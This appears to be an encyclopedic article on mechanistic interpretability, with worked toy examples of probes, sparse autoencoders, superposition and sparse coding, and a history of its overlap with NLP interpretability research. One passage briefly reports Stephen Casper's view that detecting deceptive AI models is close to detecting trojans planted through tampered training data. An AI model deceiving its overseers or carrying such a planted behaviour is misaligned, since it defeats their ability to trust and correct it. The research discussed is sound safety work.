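# Mechanistic interpretability and the earlier research on probing and sparse coding

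## What are probing, sparse coding and mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a neural network's internal numbers represent, and how the network computes an output from those numbers. The name dates from 2020, but researchers had worked on closely related problems well before then. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, trained small classifiers called probes on the internal states of language models to find out what information those states contained. Researchers in neuroscience and signal processing developed sparse coding, a family of methods that describe each data point as a sum of a few elements from a larger set. Mechanistic interpretability researchers now rely on both probing and sparse coding, and critics say these researchers adopted them without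 engaging with what others already knew.

Nobody seriously disputes that mechanistic interpretability overlaps with earlier research on probing and sparse coding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder, directly to decades of work on sparse coding. People disagree about whether the builders of the later tools credited and used the earlier results, and whether it mattered if they didn't.

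### Reading, decomposing and changing an activation vector

A language model splits text into words or parts of words and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, for every position in the text, it computes a list of numbers. This list is the activation vector (older papers usually say "hidden state"). Real ones run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, so take a toy model with three. Suppose it has reached the word "chats" in a French sentence about cats, and that its activation vector there is

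$$h = (3, 1, 2).$$

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property of the input from this vector. To build a probe for grammatical number, a researcher collects activation vectors for many words, labels each word singular or plural, and fits a set of weights. Suppose the fitted weights are $(1, -1, 1)$ with a constant of $-1$, and any score above zero means "plural". The score for "chats" is $3 - 1 + 2 - 1 = 3$, so the probe correctly labels it plural. If the probe also does well on words outside its training data, the vectors contain information about grammatical number that a weighted sum can extract. The language model may still not use that information, and Barez and colleagues list inferring "used" from "decodable" among the inappropriate uses of probing.

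Sparse coding needs no labels. It searches for a set of vectors, called atoms, such that every activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. The set is a dictionary, and "dictionary learning" is another name for the search. Suppose that the search on the toy model returned four atoms, and that a researcher named them after looking at the texts in which each one appeared:

| Name | Atom |
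|---|---|
| French text | (1, 1, 0) |
| Plural noun | (1, 0, 1) |
| Legal language | (0, 1, 1) |
| Quotation | (1, 1, 1) |

The vector for "chats" is then one part French text and two parts plural noun:

$$1 \cdot (1,1,0) + 2 \cdot (1,0,1) = (3,1,2).$$

The dictionary has four atoms for three numbers, which makes it overcomplete, so other sums give the same vector. For example, twice the quotation atom, plus the plural atom, minus the legal atom also equals $(3,1,2)$. Sparse coding selects the first sum because it uses two atoms instead of three. Mathematicians had worked out conditions under which choosing the sum with the fewest atoms gives the right answer long before anyone applied sparse coding to a language model.

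Steering changes the vector while the model runs. Adding twice the legal-language atom turns $(3,1,2)$ into $(3,3,4)$, and the later layers carry on from there, so the text that follows should drift towards legal prose. In general the operation is

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Getting $v$ does not require a dictionary. A common recipe is to average the activation vectors over texts that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't; the weights of a trained probe will also serve. If the output changes as predicted, that is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, which a probe alone cannot give. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces the behaviour, since the added vector may disturb several things at once. (In the toy case it happens not to: the plural probe still gives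 $3 - 3 + 4 - 1 = 3$.)

### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "plural noun". Researchers often assume that each feature, like the atoms above, corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly, from a strong form, that all of them are, and notes that the strong form has counterexamples in some models.

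In the toy model, each of the three numbers is the output of one neuron. The first number goes up for French text, for plural nouns and for quotations, which are unrelated. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and real networks have many such neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

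The toy model also represents four features in three dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions, is called superposition. Only three directions can be at right angles to one another in three dimensions, and overlap can cause errors. The probe's weights have a dot product of zero with the French and legal atoms but 1 with the quotation atom. A singular English noun in the middle of a quotation has the vector $(2,2,2)$, so it scores $2 - 2 + 2 - 1 = 1$, and the probe wrongly labels it plural. Researchers call this interference. It stays manageable if few features are active at the same time. High dimensions also help a great deal, because a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

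The extent of superposition in real models is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic produced superposition and polysemantic neurons in small artificial networks. They thought both phenomena would probably generalise, but were much less sure that the geometry they found would.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token from four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model gets that case right and must guess among three answers otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses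 between two answers, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

### The sparse autoencoder

Finding atoms for a real model calls for a method that can cope with billions of activation vectors. The usual choice since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that takes in an activation vector and has to reproduce it from a few active hidden units. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes how active each feature is:

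$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Each row of the matrix $W_e$ works much like a probe for which nobody supplied labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a paper on the history of the field and its name, accordingly class SAEs as unsupervised probes. The decoder then builds the vector back up:

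$$\hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the atoms. For "chats", a perfect SAE with both constants at zero would give $f = (1,2,0,0)$ and $\hat{h} = (3,1,2)$.

Training minimises the average of two terms added together. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original and the copy,

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2,$$

and the sparsity penalty is the total activity of the hidden units times a chosen price $\lambda$,

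$$\lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 = \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

Ideally, the penalty would depend on the number of active features. But that count does not change when an activity changes slightly, so training has no slope to follow, and the penalty uses total activity instead. This can favour a less accurate copy. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the perfect answer above has a total loss of $0 + 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. If the plural activity falls from 2 to 1.8, the copy becomes $(2.8, 1, 1.8)$, with an error of 0.08 and a penalty of 1.4, so the total loss is only 1.48. This is called the shrinkage effect. Several later variants of the SAE were designed largely to avoid it, for instance by keeping the $k$ largest activities and dropping the penalty. Designers also usually fix the length of every atom at one (the toy atoms ignore this rule). Otherwise the SAE could halve all its activities, double all its atoms,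 and cut the penalty without becoming any sparser.

Neither term in the training objective rewards atoms that a person can interpret. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for judging whether an SAE was working but did not find a satisfactory one, so they combined manual inspection, reconstruction error, counts of how often features fire, and tests on toy models with known answers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

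SAEs differ from older sparse coding mainly in the encoder. Classical methods usually run a separate optimisation or step-by-step search to find the activities for each vector. An SAE computes them in a single pass, which takes far less computation but is also less powerful.

### What mechanistic interpretability set out to do

The 2020 programme was much broader than this one tool. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed to explain a network part by part, as biologists came to study organisms through cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks whose algorithms people can work out; and similar features and circuits form in different models. They wanted statements specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, someone who understands a circuit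 should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. They worked out from the weights how a family of neurons in InceptionV1 detects curves, then set weights by hand to implement the same algorithm, and the copy behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that they had only anecdotal evidence for similarity across models, and that others had already suggested versions of the claims about features and similarity. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. In 2021 the programme turned to language models, which a separate community of NLP researchers had been analysing for years.

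### Four questions for a charge of rediscovery

To charge a paper with rediscovery is to say that it presented as new something that others had already established, and that its authors had not engaged with the earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe make the charge against the field in general, writing that current research is often "reinventing their methods and rediscovering their findings", where "their" refers to the early NLP researchers. But the complaints that they collected from social media differ in substance. Some say only that a result was "not new". Yonatan Belinkov, who has worked on probing since its early years, complained that one paper failed to engage with about five years of research, and the missing work included improved baselines as well as direct precedents. A missing precedent is a matter of credit, while a missing baseline can make a result look better than it is. It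 therefore helps to judge each case on four separate questions:

1. Priority: did someone publish the idea earlier?
2. Citation: did the later paper cite that work?
3. Use: did the later paper use its results, for example by running its methods or adopting its controls?
4. Consequence: did any neglect change the later paper's conclusions?

Whether neuroscientists described polysemanticity first depends on whether their concept of mixed selectivity is the same idea. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) remarks that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", which would make it an old concept under a new name. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties, from neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of the variables in a task. If that distinction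 holds, neuroscientists had a related idea, and the charge that interpretability researchers renamed an old concept is weaker.

Citation is the easiest to check, but it shows little about use. Bricken and colleagues say that their decomposition "is not new" and is of a kind common in dictionary learning, and they cite earlier papers that applied such methods to word embeddings and language models. They also tried several of the classic algorithms, but chose the SAE instead, partly because of scale and partly because they were worried that the classic algorithms might be too strong and recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. They therefore cited the earlier work thoroughly but used only part of it, keeping its formulation of the problem but not its algorithms. We can't tell from the paper whether this made the results worse, because that would require running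 both kinds of algorithm on the same activations.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input to test what the activation causes. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited the technique to a 2022 paper in a popular guide, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two papers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The 2020 papers lose credit as a result, though a newcomer who learned the technique from the guide could still apply it equally well.

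Consequence is the hardest to establish because it depends on what a paper would have concluded if its authors had used the older work. Citations can't settle this, since researchers may arrive at the same safeguards independently, or cite a safeguard without using it. For example, they might cite the literature on control tasks, which use randomly assigned labels to measure how much a probe can memorise, but never run one and report an accuracy that is mostly memorisation.

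Some researchers also disagree that reinvention is a fault. One commenter on *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objected that reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable and that the post had made a straw man of the case for it. On this view, showing that an idea appeared earlier does little to discredit the later paper, and a critic has to show that neglecting the earlier work led to a wrong or weaker result.

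## How did two communities come to study the same models separately?

In the early 2020s, two groups were studying the insides of language models with little knowledge of each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who give the fullest account of this split, call it a historical accident. In their account, mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where its aims were new, and then moved to language models, where NLP researchers already had similar aims. The newcomers built a separate community with its own websites, meetings and reading lists.

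### NLP interpretability before 2021

By 2016 NLP researchers were publishing analyses of how neural networks handle grammar. Most of these networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and updated a hidden state after each word. Interest grew after 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, began to dominate standard language tasks and people wanted to know how it worked. In November 2018 NLP researchers held the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks. It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability and analysis in July 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience before then.

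Starting in 2016 is somewhat arbitrary. Barez and colleagues cite probing papers from 2015 and go back as far as 1991, when Jeffrey Elman tracked the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence. He used principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most.

By 2023 the NLP literature on interpretability was large, and other NLP researchers used it. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and its sister conference EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023, faster growth than in any other track they compared. They also built a citation graph of 185,384 papers. Because a few famous papers can distort an average, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen interpretability paper has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another track in the same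 year. Against machine translation in 2023, the chance was 57.1%. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than interpretability that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of these 138 people, 133 considered such work important, though the survey probably attracted people who already thought so. Respondents who read a lot of interpretability research gave it less credit for progress in NLP than those who read little. Mosbach and colleagues also looked closely at very influential papers from outside the track and found that they cited interpretability findings without being driven by them. Citing interpretability research therefore doesn't always mean using it, within NLP as well as between the two communities.

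These numbers show that anyone who read ACL papers could easily find the literature, but not that a mechanistic interpretability researcher needed all of it. Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper meant to deepen understanding of how NLP models behave or work, which includes a lot of research that doesn't examine a model's internals.

### A name coined for computer vision

In 2020 much of machine learning still revolved around images. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at that year's ICML, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt. In posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe collect, Olah recalls that shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had been put off the whole subject by saliency maps told him that "all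 interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted to signal to such people that he was doing something different, so that they would give it a second look.

The name "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared publicly in March 2020 in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about vision models. It marked a real difference in computer vision but much less of one in NLP, where researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps. NLP researchers mainly studied models using probes, the geometry of activation vectors, attention maps (which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier word) and analyses of single neurons, some of which they tested by intervening on the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the mechanistic interpretability community now uses all of these methods.

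### The move to language models

Some of the Circuits researchers left OpenAI for Anthropic, where they began a new series on transformers in December 2021. The first report explicitly defined mechanistic interpretability for the first time, as reverse engineering a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. In March 2022 the group published its report on induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. Given the text "ABABA", a model can predict "B" because some heads search for an earlier "A" and others attend to the letter after it.

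NLP researchers had already described individual heads with predictable behaviour, but the Anthropic report explained how heads work together, which excited the NLP interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not treat the report as a rediscovery, but they argue that its overall goals and methods continued what that community was already doing.

Many mechanistic interpretability researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They joined because of arguments that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. After 2021, MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, became a common way into the field. Until mid-2023, the researchers shared most of their findings on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops, including one at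 MIT. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared their results would help companies build more powerful AI. The reading lists on language models in popular tutorials began with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who followed one would probably have missed the first five years of NLP work.

Many NLP researchers did not know that the mechanistic interpretability community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic interpretability researchers may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

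### The clash of 2023

In 2023 mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, and NLP researchers began to complain about them on social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Michael Saxon wrote that many people who study language models "don't meaningfully engage" with papers from ACL venues. Shauli Ravfogel complained that a post about autoencoders did not acknowledge much of the previous work, that many of its claims "were published in the past", and that this was "not atypical". In 2024 Tim Davidson found it both exciting and concerning to watch the field "rediscover manifolds with non-trivial topologies in real time" (manifolds here are curved shapes, such as rings, on which activation vectors can lie).

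Yonatan Belinkov criticised a paper on representation engineering, but also publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to ACL venues. An anonymous user posted that Anthropic should talk to the academics who had spent years on compressed sensing instead of to people who post on LessWrong. Saxon blamed the ACL as well, because its rules at the time made it harder for junior researchers to circulate and publicise their papers before review.

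Posts like these are good evidence that people were annoyed, but poor evidence that their complaints were justified. Andreas and Davidson do not name a paper, so readers cannot check their remarks as they stand. Ravfogel and Belinkov each made claims about a particular work, which readers can check against its references.

Belinkov was also one of the organisers of BlackboxNLP, who invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to join a panel on the divide in Singapore on 7 December 2023. By then some mechanistic interpretability researchers were trying to publish at general machine learning conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda conceded at the panel that this effort had not extended to the NLP tracks and workshops devoted to the same problems. In slides for a talk on their paper, they write that members of the mechanistic interpretability community rarely attend those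 venues "despite outreach".

The separation was not complete. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2023), the proceedings of the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop, includes a paper by Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, which was presented as one of the two talks in the first session. NLP researchers had opened the workshop to the newcomers months earlier by listing mechanistic interpretability among the topics in its call for papers. The ACL's rules on preprints still discouraged some of them, but the ACL had changed those rules by 2024.

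### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By this time it was hard to tell which research the name covered. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

| Meaning | What it covers | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | The explanation of induction heads | A probe that nobody has followed up with an intervention |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's activations or weights | The same probe | Tests that compare only inputs and outputs |
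| Narrow cultural | Any research by the mechanistic interpretability community | Gradient-based attribution, when members of the community use it | A 2020 study by NLP researchers that used activation patching to trace gender bias |
| Broad cultural | All research on AI interpretability | An NLP study of attention maps and grammar | A paper that only makes a model more accurate |

Some researchers would restrict the narrow technical meaning further by requiring a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. The explanation of induction heads would then not qualify, because it does not cover how the model detects that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. Few people have adopted this stricter definition.

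The narrow cultural meaning produces the strangest results. It excludes the 2020 study of gender bias because of who wrote it, although the researchers intervened on the model's internal states and so met even the narrow technical definition. Gradient-based attribution scores parts of the input or the network by how strongly the output responds to small changes in them. It falls within the narrow cultural meaning because mechanistic interpretability researchers later adopted it, even though it includes the saliency maps that Olah wanted to get away from.

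Nanda's 2022 guide to the field wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct", and described the difference in terms of culture and "research taste" rather than a strict technical definition. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper he credited with the technique, which used it to edit facts stored in a model. Andreas guessed in 2024 that the difference was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network", and Nanda's guide gives that guess some support.

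The broad cultural meaning spread because NLP researchers had reasons to adopt the name. Students were asking to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety research, had given millions of dollars in grants for it. One survey changed its title accordingly. The 2024 preprint, by Aaron Mueller, Belinkov and others, had the subtitle "A history, survey, and theoretical grounding of causal interpretability". The published version, *The quest for the right mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), describes itself as a survey of "mechanistic interpretability for NLP".

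That survey organises its history quite differently from *Mechanistic?*. Mueller and colleagues sort research by its mediators, meaning the internal units through which an input affects an output, and by how researchers search for them, so they don't need to ask which community an author belongs to. Their main criticism also applies to both communities. Most studies invent their own evaluations and share no theoretical foundations, which makes it difficult to compare methods or measure progress.

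### A complaint from inside the safety community

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made many of the same complaints as the NLP researchers in a 2023 forum post about his own community's blind spots. He wrote that safety-motivated interpretability was done at a few organisations whose members knew one another, and that he had often heard people there advise junior researchers to start on projects instead of reading much. Some of them spoke somewhat dismissively of "traditional interpretability". In a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks that Casper had co-written, only one of 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew heavily on work by safety researchers.

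Casper also alleged that the community gave new names to old ideas. For example, working out what a circuit does requires coming up with a program that would explain its behaviour. Casper considered this closely related to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification, and textbooks already explained why that is difficult. He regarded detecting deceptive models as nearly the same technical problem as detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. He made similar charges about research on disentanglement and a probing method called contrast-consistent search.

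Casper's post matters because he had no stake in defending NLP research. He also thanked Olah and Nanda for discussions and comments, so leading figures in the field knew of the criticism by 2023. But he knew of the advice to junior researchers only from conversations, and he could not say how common it was. Some of the charges of renaming are also weaker than others. One reader replied that the similarity between circuits research and program synthesis might be a reason to read the program synthesis literature, but that calling circuits research a reinvention of it was far too strong. This seems right, and Casper himself wrote that program synthesis mostly fails on large problems, so circuits researchers who ignored it may not have missed much they could use. Another reader objected that deception is less clearly defined than a trojan, since it depends on how a model reasons and need not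 appear as a sudden change in behaviour.

### How reliable is the two-community history?

The account's dates and venues are solid, but its claim that culture, not method, separated the two groups is weaker. Saphra and Wiegreffe classified each paper by its lead authors' networks and background. They labeled a paper "mechanistic" if its lead authors had entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or AI safety, and "NLP" if its lead authors had close ties to ACL interpretability. Because they sorted papers this way, the groups were bound to differ by social network. They support their separate finding that the methods were similar with many pairs of older and newer papers, but they chose the pairs themselves.

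The two groups also overlapped, despite their separate labels. Belinkov, one of the sharpest critics, co-wrote the 2020 study of gender bias that used activation patching. Nanda mistakenly credited the technique to a 2022 paper, which Belinkov also co-wrote.

The account of the clash rests on posts by about half a dozen researchers, so it cannot show how widespread the frustration was. A better test would count how often mechanistic interpretability papers cited relevant NLP papers and compare that with how often they could reasonably be expected to. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not do this, and neither do Mosbach and colleagues, who measured influence within NLP and did not single out mechanistic interpretability.

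Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote this history in *Mechanistic?*, had ties to the NLP community. Both had reviewed papers for BlackboxNLP in 2023, and they published theirs at the same workshop in November 2024, with Belinkov among the editors of the proceedings. But they thank Olah and Nanda for their feedback, and they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

Olah writes that the term he coined has become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things". Nanda's posts are mostly about outreach. In 2023 he described putting a lot of effort into rewriting one of his studies "to better fit academic interests and language" for a peer-reviewed venue. In 2024 he was glad that people with no connection to effective altruism had started to use the term. These posts treat the gap as one of audience and style. They do not address the charge that earlier researchers had already published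 some of the results. In the material that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, Nanda's admission at the panel is the closest that either he or Olah comes to addressing it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written a short history. He writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable, and that Olah was "one of the first to attempt a truly systematic research program" to understand them. He warns that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his view.

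Later retellings add little independent evidence. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) takes most of its account from *Mechanistic?*. It adds that mechanistic interpretability researchers defended themselves by arguing that detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight, but it cites nobody who said so. It also describes AI safety as the goal of both communities, whereas in *Mechanistic?* safety mainly motivated the newcomers.

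### The term in 2025 and 2026

Since 2024 the organisers of mechanistic interpretability workshops have defined the field broadly. ICML hosted the first academic workshop on the subject that year, and the announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, welcomed anything that improved understanding of model internals, "even if it's not 'traditional' mech interp". The call for papers for the next workshop, at NeurIPS, invited any research that helps people understand neural networks through their internal states (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). More than 600 people attended, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third workshop at ICML in July 2026.

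Someone in an online discussion asked whether people really apply the term "mechanistic interpretability" to linear probes, which have nothing to do with mechanisms. Another participant said yes and linked to the posters from the 2026 workshop. Researchers who still want to reverse engineer whole computations now often call their aim "ambitious" interpretability. The alternative, "pragmatic" approach uses whatever information about a model's internals helps with a practical safety problem. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 programme around the debate between the two.

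A few researchers have tried to narrow the term "mechanistic interpretability" again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reserve it for causal, falsifiable explanations of the model itself that refer to structures present in the network. A probe would not meet that standard without further experiments.

The NLP workshop, BlackboxNLP, has meanwhile moved closer to the newcomers' interests. Its call for papers (BlackboxNLP, 2026) lists mechanistic interpretability and the evaluation of steering among its topics. The workshop also set up a special track for reproducing well-known results with proper controls, such as random baselines, because popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks. A year earlier, the NeurIPS Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) to authors had also invited rigorous replications and critiques, and warned that papers that left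 out significant limitations would not be accepted.

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has authors from both groups, including Saphra, Fazl Barez and Mor Geva. Barez and Geva helped to organise the 2024 workshop at ICML, and Geva also co-wrote the study of NLP citations. Barez and colleagues say little about a clash between the groups. They describe researchers in language and vision working separately on related questions and then converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability", and they include much older research, such as Elman's, in the field's history.

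Their definition, however, is close to the narrow technical one. It requires research to examine a model's internals and support causal claims with interventions, so a probe counts only once someone has used the direction it found to change the model's behavior. A study that uses a probe without intervening could therefore be presented as "mechanistic interpretability" at the 2026 ICML workshop but fall outside the definition in a survey from the same year.

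## What had sparse coding and compressed sensing already proved?

By the time the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, neuroscientists, engineers and mathematicians had been working on sparse coding for about twenty-five years. They had practical algorithms and could prove that some of them found the right answer under stated conditions. But most of the proofs assume that the dictionary is already known, which makes the problem easier than the one a sparse autoencoder is trained to solve.

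In symbols, sparse coding describes a data point as

$$x \approx Dz.$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as an activation vector. The columns of the matrix $D$ are the $n$ atoms, and $z$ lists how active each atom is. At most $k$ of the $n$ entries in $z$ are nonzero. The toy model had $d = 3$ and $n = 4$, and "chats" needed $k = 2$.

The problem has two parts, finding $z$ for a known $D$ and learning $D$ from many data points. Compressed sensing addresses the first part, since an engineer chooses how to measure the signal and therefore knows the matrix. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call dictionary learning the more difficult problem because it must recover the matrix as well as the codes. An SAE has to recover both, since nobody knows a language model's atoms in advance.

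### Learning atoms from photographs

The best-known early result came from neuroscience. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to structure at a particular place, orientation and scale. Several groups had trained algorithms on photographs in the hope of getting detectors like these, but none had produced a full set. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), succeeded by looking for a sparse code. They took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes and learned 192 atoms by minimising (leaving out a scaling constant)

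$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(z_i),$$

where $S$ is a penalty on activity. One penalty they tried was the absolute value, which gives the same two terms that Bricken and colleagues later used to train their SAE. The other penalties gave similar results.

For each patch, the algorithm finds the best activities with the atoms held fixed. It then adjusts the atoms slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. After about 400,000 patches, most of the atoms were oriented patterns confined to a small part of the patch, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal component analysis instead gives patterns that spread over the whole patch, and most of them don't resemble the receptive fields of any known cells.

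Olshausen and Field also made artificial images from known components and checked that the algorithm recovered them. For interpretability, this test is arguably more relevant than the resemblance to the brain, because it compares the learned atoms with the correct ones. The 1996 dictionary had fewer atoms than a patch has pixels. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), emphasized overcomplete codes, the kind that superposition requires.

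### Finding the active atoms in a known dictionary

The obvious way to find $z$ is to try every set of atoms and keep the smallest set that fits. With 10,000 atoms, ten of them active, there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ sets to try. In their 2009 review of the field, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad point out that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case. Researchers mostly relied on two shortcuts.

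Matching pursuit builds up the answer one atom at a time. In the version called orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), the steps are:

1. Start with no active atoms, so the unexplained remainder is $x$ itself.
2. Scale every atom to length one and add the atom that overlaps most with the remainder.
3. Refit the activities of all the chosen atoms by least squares, and recompute the remainder.
4. Stop if the remainder is small enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

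For "chats", with $x = (3,1,2)$, the overlaps are 2.83 for French text, 3.54 for plural noun, 2.12 for legal language and 3.46 for quotation. OMP therefore picks plural noun first and gives it an activity of 2.5, leaving a remainder of $(0.5, 1, -0.5)$. It picks French text next, because that atom overlaps most with the remainder. Refitting both atoms gives the right answer, one part French text and two parts plural noun, with nothing left over. Plain matching pursuit skips the refit, so it would leave plural noun at 2.5 at this point.

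L1 minimisation, also called basis pursuit, replaces the number of active atoms with their total activity:

$$\min_z \sum_i |z_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Dz = x,$$

again with atoms of length one. This is a linear programming problem, so standard software can find the exact optimum. For noisy data the usual choice is to minimise the same objective as in SAE training, but with the dictionary held fixed.

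Sparse coding research had its own history of reinvention. Several fields had come up with the greedy method separately, and Bruckstein and colleagues note that statisticians had used it since at least the 1960s under the name "forward stepwise regression". They also trace a central concept, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns in a matrix, to equivalents in psychometrics and coding theory, and call the resemblance "striking and instructive".

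### How many active atoms are safe?

Both shortcuts can fail. A word that is one part French text and one part plural noun has the vector $x = (2,1,1)$. Twice the quotation atom minus the legal atom gives the same vector and also uses two atoms, so counting atoms can't show which sum is right. OMP returns the second sum because quotation has the largest overlap at the first step (2.31, against 2.12 for French text and for plural noun). L1 minimisation returns the first sum because its total activity is lower (2.83 against 4.88, for atoms of length one). An SAE couldn't return the second sum, since its activities can't be negative, but the classical theorems allow negative activities.

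The toy atoms overlap too much for any general guarantee to cover this case. The standard measure is the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest overlap between any two different atoms:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{|d_i \cdot d_j|}{\lVert d_i \rVert \lVert d_j \rVert}.$$

It is 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular and 1 if two of them lie on the same line. Suppose that $x = Dz$ exactly, and that the number of active atoms in $z$ satisfies

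$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Then $z$ is the unique sparsest code, and both OMP and L1 minimisation find it. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) proved this for L1 minimisation, and Tropp's *Greed is Good* gave a condition that covers both methods. For $\mu = 0.1$ the limit is $(1 + 10)/2 = 5.5$, so the theorem guarantees recovery with up to five active atoms. The toy dictionary has $\mu \approx 0.82$ and a limit of 1.11, so the theorem covers only one active atom. OMP still found the correct code for "chats", which has two active atoms, but the theorem did not guarantee that it would.

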